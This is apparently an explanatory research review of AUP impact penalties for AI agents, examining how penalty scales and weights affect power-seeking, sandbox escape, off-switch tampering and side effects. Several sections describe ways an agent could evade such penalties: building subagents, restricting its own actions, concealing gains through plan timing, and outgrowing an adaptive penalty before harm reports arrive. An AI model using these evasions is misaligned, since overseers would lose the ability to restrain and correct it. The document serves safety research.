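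The boxed agent shows both the appeal of the formula and the problem with it. The agent needs ten steps to reach a life outside worth about 240 points. Under the no-op scale, the whole escape had a scaled penalty of about 0.04. Under this formula, the total penalty is about 10, because each step of the escape is the best available action and earns nothing immediately.

Suppose we add a small job inside the box, with eight steps that give no reward and a ninth that gives 0.5. The agent's best plan is still to escape, and working on the job doesn't improve that plan, so the job has no penalty. When λ is above about 24, the penalties for escaping outweigh the reward, and the agent stays in the box and does the job, as Turner hoped.

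If the box is sealed, the job becomes the best plan. Each of its eight unrewarded steps has a scaled penalty of 1/γ, and the agent does the job only if λ is below about 0.06. Designers who tune λ in a sealed sandbox would have to set it that low to get any work from the agent. If the agent later finds a way out, the penalties for escaping will total about 0.6, and the escape will earn it 240 points. The λ that suits the agent with an escape route is about 400 times the λ that suits the agent without one, so the dependence on power has moved from the scale to the penalty weight.

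A reader of the proposal raised a related difficulty. A robot that makes paperclips may have to start by moving its arm towards the wire. This earns no reward yet, but it is penalized because it brings the robot closer to its reward. Turner replied that an optimal agent also counts later rewards, so it may move the arm anyway. But he agreed that it was strange to penalize an agent for moving towards its objective, and gave this as one reason he wasn't satisfied with the formula.

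### How the penalty depends on the alternatives

In the running example, the agent's primary reward must now serve as the auxiliary goal. The test action still acquires 100 units, but a better action is available that also takes one step. The figures below use the goal with a ceiling, r/(r + 100), and ignore immediate reward and discounting.

| Units held | Scaled penalty if the best action adds 1,000 units | Scaled penalty if the best action doubles the agent's holdings | Scaled penalty with the no-op scale |
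|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.333 |
| 900 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.0101 |
| 9,900 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

If the best action always adds 1,000 units, the penalty falls by less than a factor of four from the poorest agent to the richest, compared with a factor of about 3,300 under the no-op scale. For the goal without a ceiling, it doesn't fall at all, because 100 units are always a tenth of the 1,000 the agent could have gained.

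But a richer agent can usually gain more. If its best action doubles its holdings, the penalty for the same 100 units falls 50-fold. For the goal without a ceiling it falls 99-fold, because the cost of inaction then equals *r*, the no-op scale. Growing in small steps is also penalized less again. The amount of money or computing power an agent can acquire tends to be proportional to what it already has, so the doubling column seems the more realistic of the two for an agent that is gathering power.

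An agent might also enlarge the denominator on purpose. One commenter noted that a very good option shrinks the scaled penalty for every moderately good option, which gives the agent a reason to concentrate its opportunities in particular time steps. For example, it might give up the chance to colonize distant galaxies if doing so made the penalty for taking control of the Milky Way small. Similarly, while an offer of 100,000 units is open, taking 1,000 units has a scaled penalty of only 0.01 for the goal without a ceiling.

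Turner replied that designers can bound the reward, and that what matters is whether the buffer between reasonable and catastrophic plans remains. A bound does help, because an agent at 0.9 of its ceiling can gain at most 0.1 more, so going to 0.99 has a scaled penalty of at least 0.9 whatever other actions are available. The bound helps less with small purchases. If the best action would take the agent to the ceiling, acquiring 100 units has a scaled penalty of 0.33 for the poorest agent and about 0.01 for the richest.

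### When waiting costs almost nothing

Most opportunities last longer than one step. If the best plan is still available after a no-op, waiting only delays it, and the cost of inaction is (1 − γ) × V(s). At γ = 0.996 that is 0.4% of V(s). If the agent's learned values are off by 1%, the error is 2.5 times the scale, and an action with no real effect could have a scaled penalty of 2.5. Under the no-op scale, the same error would add about 0.01. At γ = 0.9996 the error would be 25 times the scale, so the agents that plan furthest ahead would have the least reliable penalties. Errors that affect both branches equally cancel, as they did for the paperclip.

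Errors can also make the penalty too small. An agent that learns by trial and error usually takes V(s) to be the largest of its estimated Q-values, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. When the true cost of inaction is close to zero, this overestimate can make the scale several times too large, so the agent is penalized too little for real gains in power.

Even with exact values, a small denominator can inflate the penalty. Turner remarks that the penalty is generally at most λ, but investments are an exception. Suppose an agent can give up 0.4 points now to gain 0.401 later, ignoring discounting, and has no better option. The cost of inaction is the net gain, 0.001. The numerator leaves out the immediate loss and counts the full 0.401, so the scaled penalty is 401. If the later gain were 0.5, the scaled penalty would be 5. The penalty is therefore largest for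 investments whose gain barely exceeds the loss, and an agent planning a takeover is unlikely to be choosing among those.

### The off-switch test

Turner tested the full formula in Correction, the off-switch gridworld. With the new formula, the agent left the switch alone whenever λ was above 0.125, while the older model-free agent had done so only when λ was above 1.

Reaching the goal no longer incurs a penalty, so the only deterrent is the penalty for following the best route there. Each unrewarded step incurs a penalty of roughly λ, so a threshold of 0.125 corresponds to about eight such steps before a reward of 1. Disabling the switch has the same scaled penalty as any other step along the route, because it too is the best available action. A harmless errand of the same length, with no off-switch, would have the same threshold. Designers who lowered λ until the agent did something useful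 might therefore see useful work and resistance to shutdown appear together, whereas Turner's buffer criterion requires a wide gap between them.

### The dispute over the agent's own reward

Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, objected to building the penalty from the agent's own reward, since designers don't trust that reward. Random auxiliary goals probably cover much of what people care about, but if the reward omits something people care about, a penalty built from it omits the same thing. A factory robot rewarded for reaching a workstation can earn just as much after breaking the equipment it passes, so the new formula gives it no reason to be careful. Krakovna concluded that this version could not prevent side effects even in principle.

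Turner and colleagues found support for this when they used the primary reward as the auxiliary goal in SafeLife, the larger simulated worlds of their follow-up study. The agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as one trained without a penalty, because changes in the reward it could earn did not track the damage it did. The experiment tested only the replacement of the auxiliary goals, but changing the scale could not add information that the numerator lacks.

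Turner agreed that the formula was unsuitable for environments like SafeLife. He had designed it for superintelligent agents. Such an agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, and it could get around a penalty based on random goals by holding those goals' attainable utilities constant. He argued that designers who can't stop such an agent from seeking power also can't stop it from seeking power and breaking vases.

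Krakovna was not convinced that power-seeking is the main danger even then, since pandemics and accidental nuclear wars don't require anyone to take over the world. Suppose an AI is rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory, and one escapes and kills most life on Earth. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, the AI incurs no penalty for it, although it would incur one for reading a biology textbook.

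Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned whether the formula measures power. An agent pursuing its task isn't acting optimally for its auxiliary goals, so its prospects for them rise and fall as it gains and loses resources, which makes those prospects a good, if imperfect, proxy for power. But in a world without randomness, a perfect planner knows from the start how much reward it will earn for its own goal, and nothing it does along the way changes that expectation. Any measured gain comes from comparing the plan with a one-step pause. Shah thought the result amounted to telling an agent to pursue its reward but not its long-term reward, and he preferred simpler ways of limiting optimization, such as satisficing, where the agent settles for a plan that is good enough.

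Turner replied with the example of a factory owner who asks a manager for a lot of paperclips this month and threatens to fire the manager for increasing production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that the instruction makes sense only because people have some idea of what production capacity is, and even then it is unclear whether it rules out repairing broken machines, making the staff work longer or buying better steel. It is even harder to say what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but did not answer them.

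Krakovna and Shah both suspected that, because the reward and the penalty pull in opposite directions, the agent would either do nothing or maximize its reward, depending on λ. Krakovna proposed a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, the formula would have to produce the first behaviour at some value of λ. The boxed agent does something similar when λ is above 24, but only because the value of the job is negligible compared with that of escaping. In the sealed box, the same agent would do nothing when λ is above 24 and follow its best plan when λ is below 0.06. About a year after the proposal, Turner had come to think that penalizing an agent's gains in its own goal was worse than penalizing its average gain across many goals.

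### Agents that restrict themselves

The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised an objection that none of the four changes removes. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot may incur a penalty for going near a button because it could then easily press it. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the button without a penalty. The penalty was supposed to limit what the robot is able to do, but it now limits only what the robot actually does, which is a much weaker restriction.

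Building a second agent is a more flexible way to do the same thing. The first agent gives up some of its freedom, and the second pursues the primary reward without a penalty. The first agent can then stay inactive, which never incurs a penalty.

Turner had expected the primary reward to block this move. To keep the penalty at zero, he argued, the second agent would have to hold down the first agent's ability to earn its reward, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Armstrong replied that the second agent only has to make all of the first agent's actions equally good, and can then earn the reward itself. The construction might still incur a penalty, but a commenter named Ofer had noticed a way around that too. If the agent arranges its plan so that pausing never lowers the expected reward, each step of the work looks no better than a no-op, and the numerator is zero. (Turner's rule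 for a zero denominator would stop an agent for which pausing was exactly optimal. Armstrong's version assumes a plan that is only close to optimal, so the rule doesn't apply.)

Turner pointed out that people had declared AUP doomed before and that a design change had fixed the problem each time. Armstrong answered that people had also declared impact measures sound before, and that someone had broken them each time. Turner conceded that the objection had survived all four changes and that this was some evidence it was harder than the others. He came to think it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution exists.

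Turner's last change dropped the penalty on lost power, which Armstrong found harder to evade than the penalty on gains. An agent that hands its means of acting to an independent second agent loses abilities, so a penalty on losses applies. The agent can still avoid this penalty by building a second agent that obeys its orders, because it then keeps those abilities. Armstrong's result is for a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted. It doesn't carry over directly to Turner's step-by-step comparison, where careful timing can hide losses as well as gains.

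## Leaving out the scale and adjusting the penalty weight instead

A designer can also skip the division. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which tested AUP in the SafeLife worlds, simply averages the raw changes over *n* auxiliary goals:

penalized reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Averaging keeps the penalty from growing with the number of goals, but nothing cancels the units of the auxiliary rewards, so λ has to both convert those units into primary reward and set how strict the penalty is.

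Fixing the range of the auxiliary rewards makes the size of the raw penalty roughly interpretable. If these rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can always travel between two states in either direction within *k* steps, then the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, the setting in the SafeLife experiments, this limit is 1 for one step and about 8.8 for ten steps, and it never exceeds 33.3. Moving a crate that the agent can move back in a few steps therefore has a small raw penalty. The limit still depends indirectly on the agent's power, because a more capable agent can undo more within the same number of steps.

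### The SafeLife experiments

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, creates or destroys cells next to it, and earns reward for its task. The reward doesn't depend on green cells, so the researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds, and a small disturbance can spread across the grid.

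With so many states, the researchers could no longer draw a random reward for each one. Instead, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and they trained a neural network on what it observed to compress each observation into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for it, then trained on the penalized reward for 3.9 million steps while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. (The schedule differed a little on the two harder building tasks.)

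| Task | Side effects compared with an agent trained without a penalty | Reward compared with that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| The same, with more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower |
| The same, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers also tried penalizing every difference from the starting state. This prevented more side effects than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but the agent earned less reward, and it usually earned none when yellow cells appeared at random.

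The researchers tuned their settings only on the first SafeLife task, and the λ they chose there worked reasonably well on three others without any scale. But each run trained its own compression network, and the researchers note that auxiliary rewards are not comparable across runs. A λ of 0.1 may therefore have been stricter in some runs than in others. Results did vary between randomly generated sets of levels, though nobody tested whether differences in reward scale between runs were responsible. SafeLife also gives the agent nothing like money to accumulate, so the experiments don't show whether one λ would suit an agent whose power grows.

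Arbitrary units cause a similar problem when designers add other people's future rewards to the agent's reward. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) multiplies those future rewards by "caring coefficients" that the designer sets by hand. The right coefficient for each person depends on the units of that person's rewards.

### Why λ starts low

When the researchers raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. An agent that does nothing receives no penalty, so if the penalty is severe before the agent has learned its task, doing nothing is the easiest way to improve its score. Starting with a low λ lets the agent learn the task first and then find ways to do it with fewer side effects.

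*RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with penalties for rule violations that a program can check, calls this outcome the "inaction trap". Agents trained on the penalty alone had a success rate of zero in every run.

The effect of λ on a learned policy can also be erratic. In the NeurIPS conference's published reviews of the SafeLife paper, one reviewer was surprised that a stronger penalty seemed to increase side effects in the submitted version. For exactly optimal policies, raising λ can't increase the total penalty, because it never makes a policy with a larger total penalty more attractive. A learned policy, however, may be worse at both the task and avoiding side effects. Another reviewer asked what a given percentage reduction in side effects would mean in a more realistic environment, which can't be determined from the SafeLife score.

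### The λ needed to block a harmful action

Overman and Bayati also leave out the scale, and they prove how large λ must be to guarantee safety. Suppose a harmful action earns at most B more primary reward than doing nothing, and its raw penalty is at least κ. After the penalty, its advantage is at most B − λκ, so the agent has no reason to choose it once

λ ≥ B/κ

This is sufficient, but a smaller λ may be enough if the most profitable harmful action also has a large raw penalty.

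In the running example, suppose acquiring 100 units is harmful and earns 0.05 of primary reward. The table gives the smallest λ that blocks this action.

| Units held | No ceiling, no-op scale | No ceiling, no scale | Ceiling, no-op scale | Ceiling, no scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 900 | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 4.95 | 5.5 |
| 9,900 | 4.95 | 0.0005 | 500 | 505 |

Dropping the scale solves the problem for the goal without a ceiling, and one λ works for all three agents. It hardly helps for the goal with a ceiling, because the raw penalty itself shrinks by a factor of about 1,700.

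Setting λ to 505 from the start would stop the poorest agent from acting, because using up a single unit would lower its attainable utility by 0.0025 and its reward by about 1.3. The designer could give richer agents a higher λ, but a λ that depends on the agent's situation is effectively a scale. For example, setting λ to B/κ in each state is the same as dividing the raw penalty by κ and using a penalty weight of B.

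A high λ also magnifies errors. At λ = 505, an error of 0.001 in the raw penalty lowers the agent's reward by about 0.5, even if the action has no effect. Overman and Bayati show that if the errors in the scores for any one action can add up to σ, the sufficient λ becomes B/(κ − 2σ). For the richest agent, κ is 0.000099, so σ would have to be below about 0.00005 for the bound to apply. If a harmful action has no raw penalty, as when the agent destroys something it would never have used, no λ can block it.

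### Adjusting λ after observed harm

In Overman and Bayati's method, λ changes while the agent operates. They therefore do not expect designers to calculate it in advance, and they see no need for a scale. They also let any numerical scores, such as ratings from a smaller language model, replace the Q-values.

At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest primary score minus λ times the raw penalty. It then receives a report of the harm it caused, ℓ, which ranges from 0 to 1, and updates λ:

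new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ moves. If both are 0.1, a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average only if the agent causes that much harm on one step in ten. As written, the rule can push λ below zero after a long harmless period, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for impact. The designer can prevent this by stopping λ at zero, which doesn't weaken the guarantee.

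The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, λ has changed by η times the total harm minus η × α × T. Rearranging gives

average harm = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (η × T)

So the average can stay well above α only if λ keeps rising. But there is some value, λ_max, at which the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain and it always takes the baseline action, such as doing nothing. Overman and Bayati assume that this action is harmless, so λ stops rising there. It can overshoot λ_max by at most one update, which gives

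average harm ≤ α + ((λ_max − initial λ)/η + 1) / T

The last term shrinks towards zero as the agent keeps operating. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It requires a finite number of states and actions, and a raw penalty above zero for every action except the baseline.

If the designer multiplies all the scores in the penalty by ten, λ_max falls to a tenth of its old value and the same long-run guarantee applies. In this sense the method needs no scale. But η and the initial λ are in the same units as λ_max. If the designer leaves η unchanged, each update is ten times as large relative to λ_max, so the arbitrary unit still affects how fast the agent's caution changes.

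### A gridworld with seasons

Overman and Bayati compared their rule against a fixed λ on a grid of 120 cells. The agent earns more the closer it gets to a goal, but it harms any creatures in the cells it enters. It can avoid harm by standing still. Eight species live on the grid, multiplying in summer and becoming sparse in winter over a cycle of 50 steps. Each auxiliary goal concerns the harm to one species.

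The researchers ran both agents for 70 steps from the same starting conditions in each season. The fixed λ was 0.2, and the adaptive agent had an α of 0.225.

| Season | Penalty weight | Creatures harmed | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Adaptive | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | Adaptive | 55 | 12 | 36 |

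The adaptive agent did less harm than the agent with a fixed λ in summer but almost three times as much in winter. Over both seasons, the adaptive agent harmed 116 creatures and the fixed agent harmed 107. Overman and Bayati defend the winter result by saying that each cell held fewer creatures and that exploring more earned more reward. The first point is weak because the totals already count individual creatures.

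The advantage of the adaptive rule is clearer in longer runs of 1,000 steps. Both agents caused harm on about the same share of steps, 22.9% for the adaptive agent and 22.5% for the other, but the adaptive agent earned a total reward of 70 compared with 62. Its rate of harm also varied much less between runs. However, the share of harmful steps doesn't measure how many creatures each agent harmed, and only the adaptive agent had reports of harm to learn from.

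The comparison tests adjusting λ, since neither agent used a scale. The no-op scale would have failed here because the auxiliary rewards are negative. The seasons also make the grid more or less dangerous without changing the agent's power.

### Growing faster than λ

The running example shows what can happen when the agent's power changes. Suppose the agent starts with 100 units, λ starts at 0, and α and η are both 0.1. At each step, the agent can acquire 100 more units for a reward of 0.05, and each acquisition counts as a harm of 1.

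For the goal without a ceiling, the first acquisition raises λ to 0.09, far above the 0.0005 needed to block the next one. The agent stops, λ falls back to zero over nine harmless steps, and the agent acquires another 100 units. This meets the target of one harmful step in ten, but the agent still gains 10,000 units in 1,000 steps because the rule limits how often harm occurs, not how much power the agent builds up.

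For the goal with a ceiling, the agent never stops acquiring. Blocking the first acquisition would take a λ of 0.3, but λ is still 0. After ten acquisitions, λ is 0.9, but blocking the next one would take 7.8. By the time the agent holds 9,900 units, λ is 8.8 but would have to be 505. The required λ grows roughly with the square of the agent's holdings, while the actual λ rises by the same amount each time.

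Increasing η to 0.6 makes the agent pause after two acquisitions, but λ drifts down during the pause and the agent soon starts again. Within a few more acquisitions, the required λ is rising faster than the actual λ. A higher η only delays this, as long as α is above zero and the offers continue.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which assumes a finite number of states and therefore some limit on what the agent can hold. If that limit makes λ_max equal to 505, the bound at η = 0.1 is α + 5,051/T. Average harm can't exceed 1, so the bound adds no restriction for about the first 5,600 steps, and the agent needs only 98 steps to reach 9,900 units.

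Setting α to zero would prevent the drift, since λ would never fall. At η = 0.7, the agent would then stop for good after a single acquisition. But every false report of harm would make the agent permanently more cautious, and enough of them would stop it from doing anything useful.

### A first catastrophe

A rule that responds to observed harm works well when harms are frequent and small. If a delivery robot sometimes scuffs the furniture, each scuff does little damage and helps show what λ should be. After a few dozen scuffs, the robot may be about as careful as its owners want.

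A catastrophe provides that information too late. Until it happens, every harmless step lowers λ and makes the agent less cautious. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a λ of 5 falls to zero after 5,000 harmless steps, so an agent with a long safe record may be least restrained when it first gets the chance to cause a disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring individual actions.

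The target can be met even if the catastrophe occurs, because one disaster in 1,000 steps is an average harm of 0.001, well below an α of 0.01. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, the designer must either count a catastrophe the same as a much smaller harm or give ordinary harms such low values that λ barely responds to them. In his doctoral thesis, Turner makes the general point that people cannot handle extinction risks by trial and error. People built cars first and added seatbelts later, and the delay led to deaths but not to extinction.

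Late reports make this worse. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to D steps adds only D/T to their bound, which is negligible in the long run. But in the running example, if reports arrive 100 steps late, the agent could grow from 100 units to more than 9,900 before λ rises. By then it might be able to stop people from reporting harm.

The designer could instead set λ to B/κ before the agent starts and never lower it. That requires a lower bound on the raw penalty of catastrophes nobody has seen. Turner's buffer between reasonable and catastrophic plans requires something close to this.

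### Penalty weights in recent work

Nayebi, whose AUP penalty also has no scale, sets the weights in advance. The agent's reward has five parts, and the four safety parts, including the AUP penalty, have larger weights than the task. If the task's utility lies between −B and B, the weight on the AUP penalty must be more than 2B/|c| times the weight on the task, where c is a constant between −1 and 0. This bound has the same form as B/κ, since 2B is the most the agent could gain on the task by switching actions, so a small |c| again requires a very large weight.

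Nayebi's guarantee for agents that act over many steps is much more restrictive. It requires the AUP penalty's safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is at least the sum of the four safety weights. That margin is always smaller than the AUP weight, which is the smallest of the four, so M is more than four times the margin. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means that γ < 1/9 and the agent barely looks past its next step. No choice of weights can satisfy the condition when γ is 1/9 or higher, although Nayebi suggests increasing the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1.

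For language models, Nayebi proposes measuring the AUP penalty as a distance between the model's internal representations. Those distances have no natural unit either, so a designer would have to rescale them to a fixed range or choose a new weight for each model.

Training may also rescale the penalty even if the formula doesn't. GRPO, a method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times, then standardizes the rewards for those attempts by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose one of eight attempts breaks a rule and the other seven earn equal rewards. The standardized reward for the bad attempt is about −2.6, whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000.

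*TAP* (2026) multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8 for agents that could check for risks before acting. Most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agents still rarely checked first. An AUP penalty should behave the same way under GRPO once it accounts for most of the reward variation within a group, because λ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels out. Overman and Bayati's method avoids this because it applies λ after training, when the agent chooses an action.
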